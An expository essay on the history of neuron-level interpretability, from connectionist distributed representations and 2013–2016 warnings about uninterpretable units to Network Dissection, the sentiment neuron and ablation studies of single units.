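# From early warnings about uninterpretable neurons to mechanistic interpretability of transformers

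## Units, directions and features

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Its behaviour comes from numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Anyone with access to a trained network can print its weights, but working out what they compute is much harder. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse engineer this computation. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe its goal as a complete specification of what a network computes, potentially as explicit as pseudocode.

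Reverse engineering a neural network has to start from some list of its parts. The obvious candidates are its units, often called neurons, because the architecture already defines them. Between 2013 and 2016, several researchers, including the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, warned that a single unit might not mean anything by itself. Researchers have since proposed several other candidates, and in October 2026 the single neuron became a serious candidate again.

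### A layer of two units

Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and passes that sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The incoming numbers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Unit A has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or about 0.67. Unit B has the weights −1.22, −0.03 and 3.05, and its sum is 1.57. Both sums are positive and the ReLU leaves them as they are. (Their layer has one more unit, whose sum is −3.02. The ReLU turns that into 0.)

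The pair (0.67, 1.57) is the activation vector of units A and B for this input. It corresponds to a point on a plane, with unit A's activation on the horizontal axis and unit B's on the vertical axis. A different input usually gives a different point. Large networks have layers with thousands of units, so their activation vectors are points in a space with thousands of axes, but the geometry works the same way.

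A direction is a weighted combination of units. For example, the direction (0.71, 0.71) weights A and B equally, and the activation vector above has a value of about 1.6 along it (0.71 × 0.67 + 0.71 × 1.57). Unit A is itself the direction (1, 0) and unit B is (0, 1), but the plane has infinitely many other directions.

Units can look mixed when features lie along directions between them. Suppose that training has put "cat" along (0.71, 0.71) and "car" along (0.71, −0.71), in a layer without a ReLU. Unit A then has the value 0.71 for a picture of either a cat or a car. A researcher who watched only unit A would call it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. But the value along the "cat" direction is 1 for the cat and 0 for the car, so this direction separates the two. Bereska and Gavves list such misalignment between features and units as the most trivial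 of several possible reasons why units look mixed.

The word "unit" has a slightly different meaning in convolutional networks, the standard design for images through most of the 2010s. In these networks, a set of weights called a filter slides across the whole image and produces a map of values instead of one number. Many researchers treat the whole filter as one unit. Feucht and Bau point out that others call it a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in the map.

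### One unit per concept, or a pattern over many

The simplest hope is that each unit of a trained network stands for one nameable property. Bereska and Gavves observe that understanding a whole network would then be as tractable as describing all of its units and their connections.

The alternative to giving each entity its own unit comes from connectionism, a movement in 1980s cognitive science that modelled thought with networks of simple units. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called the one-unit-per-entity scheme a local representation. They granted that it is easy to understand, since the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. They instead defended distributed representations, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in representing many entities.

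One of their arguments was about generalization. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning changes the connections of the units that are active in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of those units, so the network also becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions. If each animal had its own single unit, the change would not affect the gorilla unit, and the designer would have to add a separate process to generalize from chimpanzees to gorillas.

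They also argued that units with large, overlapping zones can encode information more efficiently than units with small, separate ones. If a group of on-off units has to encode the position of a dot on a plane, a local scheme divides the plane into small separate zones and gives each zone a unit. With 10,000 units, that makes a grid of 100 by 100, so accuracy along a line grows only with the square root of the number of units. If the zones are instead large overlapping circles, a unit switches on or off whenever the dot crosses the edge of a circle, which changes the code. Accuracy therefore depends on how many edges a line crosses, and that number is proportional to n × r, where n is the number of units and r is the radius of the circles. In k dimensions, it is proportional to n × rᵏ⁻¹. Increasing the radius thus makes each unit less specific but the whole pattern more precise. For an edge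 segment in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers to describe, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate.

This trick, which they called coarse coding, has a price. It works only when the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. When dots crowd together each circle contains several, and the pattern no longer settles which combination is there. (Sparsity is also a condition of superposition, the much later idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions.)

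In Hinton and colleagues' account, single units can still have meaning. A unit can stand for a set of items, and the active units together pick out the one item that belongs to all of their sets. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gives an example from Rumelhart and McClelland's model of English past tenses. One feature in the model was "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". This feature has a very fine-grained meaning, and the word "go" was a large pattern over many such features.

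Smolensky rejected what he called the conceptual unit hypothesis, which holds that a single unit means roughly what a word means. A traditional AI program can use symbols with simple meanings because it can perform arbitrarily complex operations on them. A connectionist network has only simple numerical operations, so he argued that its meanings must be complex. On his account, a concept is a complex pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.

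The features of the past-tense model came from linguistic theory, though. Smolensky admitted that there was no general answer yet to what units represent, and he saw the analysis of hidden units (neither input nor output, with a role determined by training) as one way to find out. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of compositionality in language and neural networks, traces to his 1986 work a stronger doubt that learned representations may not match the features a theorist would propose, and may have no short psychological description at all. In 1988 this was still a hypothesis about cognition. Smolensky called the case for connectionist alternatives a hunch and expected a substantial empirical assessment of it to be at least a decade away.

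### When the axes matter

Researchers look at single units partly because of the architecture, even if concepts can be patterns across units.

Suppose a layer has the activation vector h, and the next layer reads it only linearly, by computing Wh for some weight matrix W. If we apply a rotation R to h and replace W with WRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation, the next layer computes WRᵀRh. The two rotations cancel, so the result is still Wh. For example, if h is (1, −1) and W is (3, 1), then Wh = 3 − 1 = 2. A rotation of 45 degrees turns h into (1.41, 0) and W into (1.41, 2.83), and the product is still 2. Unit B, the second coordinate of h, has changed from −1 to 0, but nothing downstream has changed. Any theory about what unit B means in such a layer therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and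 colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument for a network of two linear layers.

A ReLU breaks the symmetry. Let z = (1, −1) be the sums before the ReLU, and let R be the same rotation of 45 degrees.

- Rotating before the ReLU gives ReLU(Rz) = ReLU(1.41, 0) = (1.41, 0).
- Rotating after the ReLU gives R ReLU(z) = R(1, 0) = (0.71, 0.71).

The results differ, and the next layer cannot recover the original output by rotating back. Undoing the rotation on (1.41, 0) gives (1, −1), but the original network passed on (1, 0) because the ReLU had set unit B's negative value to zero. The rotated copy had no negative values, so the ReLU changed nothing.

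Because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, the axes of such a layer differ from all other directions, and researchers call them a privileged basis. One can still reorder the units without harm, but one cannot mix them. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that individual neurons in such a layer are more likely to be meaningful on their own, which is a reason to examine them. Bereska and Gavves say more cautiously that features in a privileged basis can line up with neurons but need not. Only experiments can show whether they do in a given network.

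### The transformer

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017, and it became the standard architecture of language models. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block), which processes each token separately. After the final layer, a matrix turns the sum at the last token into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because each block adds its output to the sum, Ferrando and colleagues can split the score for a token into contributions from every part of the model.

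An attention block consists of several attention heads. Each head uses its QK (query-key) matrix to compare the vector at the current token with those at the same and earlier positions, and gives each position a weight. Its OV (output-value) matrix determines what information the head takes from those positions and writes into the current stream. For example, to continue "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" and not "have", the model needs information at the last token that the subject is a single report. It has to use attention to get it there, because only attention moves information between tokens.

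The MLP multiplies the residual vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by another matrix to map them back to the residual stream. The numbers in the middle are its neurons. Each neuron has a vector of input weights, which determines what patterns activate it, and an output vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation.

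MLP neurons therefore form a privileged basis, because they sit behind a nonlinearity. Blocks read from the residual stream and add to it through matrices, so by the rotation argument its axes are close to arbitrary. The normalization before each block doesn't single out individual axes either, once the learned scale of each coordinate is folded into the next matrix. The variant in Llama 2 rescales the vector by its overall size, which a rotation leaves unchanged. The older variant also subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction with equal weight on every coordinate, but no individual axis. Ferrando and colleagues accordingly reserve "neuron" for values that come after an elementwise nonlinearity and use "unit" or "dimension" for the rest.

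### Two tests of a claimed feature

A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that a network represents and uses. If someone claims that a unit stands for snow, the easiest check is to find the inputs that excite it most, its top-activating examples, and see whether they all show snow. Researchers can also construct an input, a method that Feucht and Bau trace to Dumitru Erhan in 2009. They start from an arbitrary image and adjust it step by step to raise the unit's value, while keeping the overall size of the input fixed. In a network trained on handwritten digits, units in early layers responded most strongly to lines and curves in particular places, and units in late layers to whole digits. Both methods show only what excites a unit most. A unit whose strongest examples are all snow might also respond somewhat less strongly to lace, and a researcher who looked only at those examples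 would miss it.

A collection of snowy pictures that activate a unit does not show that the network uses the unit. Testing that requires an intervention. The simplest is ablation, which means removing a component's activation or fixing it at some value, often zero, and observing the output. Smolensky was already discussing "ablation" studies of the text-to-speech network NETtalk in 1988, though he was interested in how such systems degrade in general. In later work that Feucht and Bau describe, setting a single "snow" unit to zero in a network that classifies scenes lowered its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. In a network that generates pictures of churches, zeroing twenty units that seemed to correspond to trees removed more than half of the tree pixels. This is decent evidence about the twenty units as a group, but weaker evidence about any one of them. Researchers can also switch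 units on. Activating "door" units made the generator add doors, but only where a door made sense and never in the sky, so a unit's effect evidently depends on what the other units are doing.

Both tests require a candidate, and they work as well on the direction (0.71, 0.71) as on unit A. They also depend on the researcher's label. Wes Gurnee and coauthors, in a study of language models that Feucht and Bau discuss, raise the possibility that a small model has one feature for text in capitals where a larger one has separate neurons for acronyms, Python constants and people shouting on the internet. The definition of a feature is also disputed. Ferrando and colleagues use the word for properties of the input that a human can interpret. Bereska and Gavves prefer to define features as the parts of a representation that can't be broken down into simpler independent parts, whether or not anyone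 has named them. If they are right, a direction with a clear label could still be the researcher's own construction, and a direction nobody can name could be a real feature. This leaves open which parts of a network are its own meaningful parts.

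## The warnings of 2013 to 2016 about single units

By 2013, researchers usually judged what a unit in an image network stood for by looking at the images that activated it most. The habit of reading units one by one came from older computer vision systems, in which engineers chose every feature (a histogram of colours, say) and could link each coordinate to something in the picture. But nobody chooses the features of a trained network. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) pointed out that reading units individually assumes they form "a distinguished basis", a set of axes better suited to reading off meaning than any other. They tested this assumption by also looking at the images that most strongly activated random directions.

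### Random directions

Let φ(x) be the activation vector that a layer produces for the image x, and let e_i be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. The inner product ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩ is then the activation of unit i. Szegedy and colleagues took images that were not used in training and picked out those with the highest ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩. They then did the same with a random direction v in place of e_i. If individual units carry the meaning, the images for a unit should look more closely related to one another than the images for a random direction.

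Szegedy and colleagues tried this on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. On the digits, the top images for one unit were almost all twos, and they described the unit as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke". One random direction also produced a row of twos, and they described that direction as sensitive to a "lower left loop". Another random direction produced mostly fives. On the photographs, the rows of top images looked meaningful to them whether they came from a unit or from a random mixture of units. They concluded that the units are no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer. They also concluded, more boldly, that most of the semantic information is in the space of activations as a whole and not in the individual units.

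They saw an even stronger case of this in the word vectors of Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, who had trained a simple model to assign each word a list of numbers. Directions in the space of these vectors encode relations between words. For example, subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the one for "Italy" gives a vector close to that for "Rome". The model compares words through inner products, which stay the same when all the vectors rotate together. Training therefore doesn't favor any particular set of axes, and a single coordinate of a word vector is unlikely to mean anything.

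Image classifiers also use directions, and we can see this without judging rows of pictures. The final layer of a classifier computes the score for each class as a weighted sum of the units below it. The weights for "ostrich" therefore define a direction in the last hidden layer, which need not lie along one unit's axis. These directions are a better place to start than the units for learning what information the network uses from that layer.

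This is a good case for taking directions seriously, but the experiment with random directions supports it less than it seems to. The abstract refers to "various methods of unit analysis", while the experiments on units used only one method, top images, on two networks. Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows of images by eye. They didn't score how coherent each row was, report how many units and directions they had looked at, or use raters who were blind to where a row came from. They state that they chose the examples of misclassified images later in the paper strictly at random, but they don't say this about the rows. The labels are also rather broad, since one like "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" fits many digits.

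There is a deeper problem, which better raters wouldn't fix. Random directions can pass this test even in a layer where the units are exactly the right parts. Suppose unit A responds only to a round top and unit B only to a straight base. Twos have both and give the vector (1, 1), zeros give (1, 0), and ones written with a foot give (0, 1). Now take two directions that mix the units:

- Along (0.8, 0.6), twos score 1.4, zeros 0.8 and ones 0.6, so the top images are all twos.
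- Along (0.8, −0.6), twos score 0.2, zeros 0.8 and ones −0.6, so the top images are all zeros.

Both rows look coherent, although A and B are meaningful by construction and the mixtures are not. This happens because similar images have similar activation vectors, so the images furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. A coherent row is therefore poor evidence that a unit is meaningful, yet most researchers had been relying on that evidence. The coherent rows for random directions don't show that the units are meaningless, either.

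The result was not inevitable, because a random mixture of thousands of units could have produced a jumble, which would have favoured units. Testing whether units are better than other directions requires scoring both against a fixed standard. Other researchers later did this by rotating the basis and counting how many of the new axes still matched a human concept.

Top images also cover only the top of the activation range. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis does not explain how the network behaves on the rest of its inputs. The other finding in their paper makes this limit look serious. Changing a correctly classified photograph so slightly that a person barely notices can make AlexNet call it an ostrich. The average distortion across 64 such photographs was about 0.0065, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1. So even a good description of how a layer responds to ordinary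 photographs may fail for nearly identical images.

### Are the axes arbitrary?

The same warning appears in the online notes for CS231n, Stanford's course on convolutional networks. In an unfinished page on ways to visualize what these networks learn, the author writes that one problem with top images is that a ReLU neuron does not necessarily have any meaning by itself. The author recommends thinking of several ReLU neurons together as the axes of a space in which image patches form a cloud of points. A neuron's top images are then the ones at the edge of the cloud along its axis. The author calls these axes arbitrary and credits Szegedy and colleagues with arguing the point further.

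The page is unsigned, undated and marked as a draft. It can't be older than December 2014, because it lists methods published then. Karpathy, who taught the course while he was a doctoral student at Stanford, probably wrote it, but the evidence is circumstantial. CS231n's *Understanding and visualizing ConvNets*, a write-up of the winter 2016 lecture on this material, calls the lecture one of "Andrej's favorite lectures to give". Somebody at Stanford also filed a copy of a sister page, CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, under Karpathy's name. He was not the only teacher of the course, so someone else could have drafted the page.

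The author argues that the axes are arbitrary because neurons in a convolutional network operate linearly over their input space, so any rotation of that space changes nothing.

This is true of the space a neuron reads from, where matching rotations of the inputs and weights cancel. But a neuron's top images depend on its value after the ReLU, and rotating before the ReLU gives a different result from rotating after it, as the pair (1, −1) showed.

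The ReLU also confines the cloud of patches to one corner of the space, because no coordinate can be negative after a ReLU. The edges of that corner run along the axes of the units. With n units, a random direction lies inside the corner only if all n of its weights are positive. The chance of this is 1 in 2ⁿ, which is less than one in a thousand for ten units. So nearly every direction that Szegedy and colleagues drew at random subtracted some units from others, and its value could be negative, which a ReLU unit's value cannot be.

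Max pooling, which many convolutional networks including AlexNet use, also depends on the axes. It keeps the largest value in each channel across neighbouring positions in the image. If the vectors at two neighbouring positions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), pooling gives (1, 1). A rotation of 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and pooling then gives (0.71, 0.71). The first result has length 1.41 and the second has length 1. Since rotations never change the length of a vector, no later rotation can turn one into the other.

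The argument therefore works for word vectors and for the residual stream of a transformer, but not for the ReLU neurons it was meant to cover. The more careful claim holds without the argument, since a neuron in a privileged basis can still lack any meaning of its own, but it doesn't follow that the axes are arbitrary.

If the axes were arbitrary, the remedy would be fairly simple. A layer could have one feature per dimension, all at right angles, and a researcher would only need to find the rotation that lines them up with the neurons. Until then, individual neurons would look mixed. The much later essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of several ways for neurons to be polysemantic without superposition. Szegedy and colleagues and the course notes warned about looking along the wrong axes, but neither claimed that a layer stores more features than it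 has dimensions.

### Karpathy's quote detector

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Karpathy (2015) trained such networks to predict the next character of a text and described the work in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, a blog post of 21 May. He then coloured the text according to the activation of one cell at a time, to see where each cell switched on and off.

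In a network trained on Wikipedia's source text, Karpathy found a cell that was highly active inside web addresses and inactive outside them. Another switched on inside the double square brackets that mark a link, but only after the second opening bracket. He thought a different cell probably tracked whether there had been one bracket or two. A third cell's activation changed steadily from the opening brackets to the closing ones, which would give the network a rough measure of how far into the link it was. He chose these examples because they looked interesting or interpretable, and added that many cells didn't.

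Karpathy also estimated that about 5% of the cells had learned "quite interesting and interpretible algorithms" (his spelling), while a large portion did nothing interpretable. His Shakespeare network had three layers of 512 cells, so 5% would be about 77 of its 1,536 cells. But he doesn't explain how he counted, which network the figure refers to, or where he drew the line between interpretable and not, so the figure is best read as an impression. He called his own conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is huge, high-dimensional and largely distributed. Whoever wrote the course notes, Karpathy warned under his own name that most single cells would not make sense.

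A few weeks later, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, documented the interpretable cells more carefully. They trained networks on *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and on the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). One cell acted as a counter for line length, with a value that started high and slowly fell with each character until the next line began. Other cells switched on inside quotations, inside comments in the code, or inside the parentheses after an "if". Another cell's activation grew as the code became more deeply indented. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had shown such cells in a network trained on real data before.

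To see why a single cell might do a job like this, it helps to know how these networks store information. Karpathy and colleagues mostly studied the LSTM (long short-term memory), in which each memory cell updates its value c by the rule

new c = f × old c + i × g

Here f is the forget gate, which controls how much of the old value the cell keeps, and i is the input gate, which controls how much of the new content g it adds. Both gates lie between 0 and 1, g lies between −1 and 1, and each cell has its own f, i and g. Karpathy and colleagues remark that it is a simple exercise to write down weights that make a cell track quotations, and it goes roughly like this:

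- At an opening quotation mark, f = 0, i = 1 and g = 1, so c becomes 1.
- Inside the quotation, f = 1 and i = 0, so c stays at 1.
- At the closing quotation mark, f = 0 and i = 0, so c returns to 0.

The network learned these rules during training, and it wasn't obvious that it would. Training adjusts the weights by passing error signals backwards through the steps of the sequence, and Karpathy and colleagues cut these signals off after 100 characters. No signal could directly connect a closing quotation mark to an opening one further back than that. Even so, one cell kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters. The researchers hypothesized that it had learned on shorter quotations and generalized to longer ones.

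If nothing refreshes a cell, it can hold a value for 230 characters only if its forget gate stays very close to 1. With the gate at 0.99, about 10% of the original value is left after that many characters, compared with about 79% at 0.999. Karpathy and colleagues measured the gates and found several cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, which made these cells nearly perfect at accumulating and keeping information.

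The quote detector, a single cell that follows quotations cleanly, is decent evidence that the axes matter in an LSTM, which counts against the view that meaning is in the space and not the unit. If the direction for "inside a quotation" were random in a layer of 512 cells, its weight on a typical cell would be about 0.04 (one divided by the square root of 512), and its largest weight would rarely exceed 0.2, so no cell would follow quotations cleanly. The update rule suggests why the axes matter. The gates act on each cell separately, and a rotation would mix cells that have to be kept or erased independently.

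Searching hundreds of cells for ones that fit a description will always turn up a few matches by chance, but chance is an implausible explanation for a cell that stays active through 230 characters of quoted text.

Karpathy wrote that the network was "likely" using the web-address cell to remember where it was, but he didn't test this with an intervention, such as switching the cell off. Karpathy and colleagues do have indirect evidence that their networks use long-range information. They compared their best LSTMs with a model that predicts each character from the previous 20 only. On *War and Peace*, the LSTM had a loss of 1.082 against 1.195 for the 20-character model (lower is better), and on the Linux code 0.84 against 0.889. The LSTM's biggest advantages were on special characters that require long-range reasoning. The network must therefore have been using information from beyond the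 last 20 characters, but this doesn't establish that it relied on the single cells they had coloured in, because other cells could have carried the same information.

The 5% figure is also compatible with the network spreading other information across many cells. One cell can record whether a quotation is open, but the topic of a paragraph may not fit in one cell. It would be a mistake to treat the quote detector as typical, or to conclude that the uninterpretable cells had no meaning. Karpathy had only the colouring to go by, and a cell whose job depends on what other cells are doing might look like noise when viewed alone.

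### The turtle and the scuba diver

In image networks, the strongest early sign that single units might be mixtures came from a better method for visualizing them. Researchers could already construct an image that excites a unit as much as possible. But a unit for "grocery store" has to respond both to rows of fruit and to the front of the shop, and earlier methods tended to blend such things into one picture with odd colours and stray fragments. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, set out to draw each kind of image separately, and called these kinds the facets of a unit.

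Their method starts with the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that most activate a hidden unit. It takes the layer's activation vector for each image, reduces the vectors to two dimensions, and sorts the resulting points into clusters. In each cluster, it averages the 15 images nearest the centre. The usual procedure for constructing an image that activates the unit then starts from this blurry average, so each cluster yields its own picture.

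Nguyen and colleagues applied the method to a close variant of AlexNet with eight layers. Units in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets. From the third layer on, the facets grew more varied, at first in rotation and colour and later in the number and type of objects. Having several facets doesn't make a unit polysemantic, because the facets can be different appearances of one thing. In the eighth layer, where training assigns each unit to one class, the "bell pepper" unit had facets for red, green and yellow peppers, and the "movie theater" unit had facets for the seats inside and the building outside.

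Layers six and seven are fully connected, so each of the 4,096 units in either layer takes input from every unit in the layer below. These units often looked like "an amalgam of very different, high level concepts", which Nguyen and colleagues believed was a new result. One unit in layer six seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. The 15 images that activated it most included turtles and scuba divers, but also whales and sharks, so the researchers suggested that "something underwater" might best describe it.

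This suggestion makes the example a much weaker case of mixing than it first appears, because "something underwater" is a single and fairly natural property, while "turtle and scuba diver" sounds like an arbitrary pair. A researcher who had seen only the first pictures would have called the unit polysemantic, but might not have after seeing a few more examples.

Nguyen and colleagues saw two possible explanations for the amalgams, which could both be true. Their facets might not be pure, in which case more clusters or a different objective would have separated the turtles from the divers. Or the units might really be amalgams, or stand for abstract concepts, because the network uses them to recognize many different classes. In a caption, they wrote that such units probably take part in a distributed code of abstract concepts, which is close to what the connectionists had proposed in the 1980s.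 They tried to decide between the explanations with two other methods, which trace a unit's activation back to the parts of the input responsible for it, but neither revealed whether the units were truly amalgams.

There are also reasons to be careful with the pictures themselves. Nguyen and colleagues hand-picked the hidden units in their main figure to show variety, so the figure doesn't show how common amalgams are. The starting image also sometimes affects the result. When they started from a blend of two photographs, the procedure often settled on one kind of image or the other, so some of the difference between facets may come from the starting image. In other cases the starting image made no difference. For one unit, a white photocopier and a truck both turned into what looked like a yellow dog. The method also leaves out weaker responses, much as the rows of Szegedy and colleagues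 did, because it uses only the 2% of images that activate the unit most.

Nguyen and colleagues left the amalgams to future research. The disagreement has lasted. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the classic evidence for arbitrary mixtures in image networks had been misread, partly because the tools for looking at units had been too weak.

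## Experiments that found meaning in single units

Looking at top images could not settle whether units are more meaningful than other directions, because the top images for almost any direction look coherent. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), from a group at MIT, replaced this judgement by eye with a score for how well each unit of an image network picks out things that people had already labelled, such as lamps. When the group rotated the axes of a layer, the new axes scored far worse than the old ones, which is good evidence that training had made the units special.

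### Scoring a unit against labelled pictures

The method needs pictures in which somebody has marked what is where. Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections into a dataset they named Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so Broden records which part of a picture is lamp and which part is wall. The scoring of a unit (here a whole filter, with its map of values) then goes as follows:

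1. Run every picture through the network and collect the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
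5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

The score of a layer is the number of different concepts that have a detector, so ten lamp units count once.

If a unit marks 100 pixels, 60 pixels show a lamp, and 40 are both, the IoU is 40/120, or 0.33. The cut-off of 0.04 is much lower. When the marked region and the concept are equally large, an overlap of about 8% is enough to pass. But high scores are often out of reach because a unit marks only 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, a unit whose marked pixels all lie on the concept would score only 0.1, and a unit that marked pixels at random would score about 0.005. Passing the cut-off therefore means doing much better than chance, but it doesn't mean that the unit follows its concept closely.

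Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against human judgement, using an AlexNet trained to recognize places. In its last convolutional layer, human raters could confirm a description for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, raters accepted the automatic label 71% of the time and a label written by a person 91% of the time. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, since Broden has few words for the simple patterns that units detect there.

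### Rotating the layer

Bau and colleagues took the finding of Szegedy and colleagues as their default hypothesis. If interpretable concepts lie along most directions, randomly rotating the network's representation should replace one set of concepts with another of about the same size. If training instead aligns concepts with individual units, the rotation should leave fewer concepts.

They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that last convolutional layer, which made each new axis a mixture of all the units. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. They also tried partial rotations and found that larger rotations reduced the number more.

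The rotation doesn't affect what the network can do, because the next layer can undo it before using the values. In a longer version of the same work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also retrained the upper layers from scratch without undoing the rotation. The network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated layer and 51.9% with the original, so the rotated layer was almost as useful, even though its axes matched far fewer concepts.

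The longer version also has an example that helps to reconcile this result with the earlier one. For most concepts, the best unit beat the best rotated axis both in its top images and in its IoU. For heads, however, the top images of a rotated axis looked highly consistent, and only the IoU over the whole dataset showed a worse match. The IoU also counts the weaker responses within the top 0.5% and all the heads that the axis fails to mark. Someone who looked only at the top images, as Szegedy and colleagues did, would have missed the difference.

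Random mixtures of 256 units are a weak baseline, though. Suppose each of the network's real features were spread equally over three units. Each of those units would lie at 55 degrees to the feature, and a typical random axis at about 86 degrees. The units would still score much higher than the random axes, even though no single unit was a real feature. Bau and colleagues mention earlier evidence that concepts often align with combinations of several units, which their method cannot find because it scores units one at a time. Their experiment therefore rules out the view that all directions are equally meaningful, but it doesn't show that single units are the best directions.

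The alignment also depends on training. Adding batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but made its units noticeably less interpretable. Evidently, a network can classify well without units that match concepts. Bau and colleagues suspected that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

### The sentiment neuron

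The most famous single unit of this period comes from a language model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (nearly the same as a character in English text) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They gave the model no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

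To see what the model had learned, the researchers fed it new reviews, recorded the values of its 4,096 units after the last character, and trained a linear classifier on those values to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They used an L1 penalty, which pushes a classifier to rely on few inputs. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier used surprisingly few units, which led the researchers to one that was highly predictive of sentiment by itself.

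A single threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of film reviews from the IMDB website correctly. All 4,096 units together reached 92.88%, and the best existing system reached 94.09%. (The 91.8% in OpenAI's announcement, a record at the time, came from the full set of units on a different dataset.)

Radford and colleagues took the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% to suggest that the model stores almost all its information about sentiment in this one unit. That goes a little too far, because other units could hold the same information, and adding them would barely improve the classifier. They also intervened on the unit, which Karpathy had not done with his quote detector, by fixing its value at 1 or −1 while the model generated reviews. With the value at 1 it produced praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and with the value at −1 it produced complaints, although some of these still contained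 a positive sentence. The unit therefore influences the text the model generates, as well as tracking the sentiment of its input.

It is less clear how far the result extends. Radford and colleagues chose product reviews because they resembled the test data, and sentiment is probably the most useful thing for predicting the rest of a review. OpenAI found that the model did worse the more a text differed from reviews. Finding one clean unit for a dataset's main theme also reveals little about the other 4,095 units.

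### Do selective units matter?

A unit can have a clear preference and still contribute little to the network's output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that prefer one class matter more than units that don't. They measured preference with an index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

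Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that is active for only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes. Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on test images.

In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalization lowered selectivity,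 which fits the drop in concept detectors that Bau and colleagues had seen. They concluded that methods based on highly selective units, or on finding a unit's ideal input, "may be misleading".

However, their index measures how strongly a unit prefers one class, and a unit can be meaningful without doing so. Six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are animals. A unit that responded equally to all six and never to a vehicle would be a perfect animal detector, but its selectivity would be only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with mutual information, which takes into account information about several classes. But they acknowledged that they hadn't measured selectivity for features, so their findings might not apply to a unit that detects wheels or fur.

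The bigger problem is that they averaged the damage over all classes, which can hide nearly all of the damage to a single class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment on AlexNet and a more modern network, and measured each class separately. Removing a "bed" unit from AlexNet lowered its overall accuracy on places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered its accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a "waterfall" unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. With 365 classes, a 50-point loss on one of them lowers the average by only 0.14 points. For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

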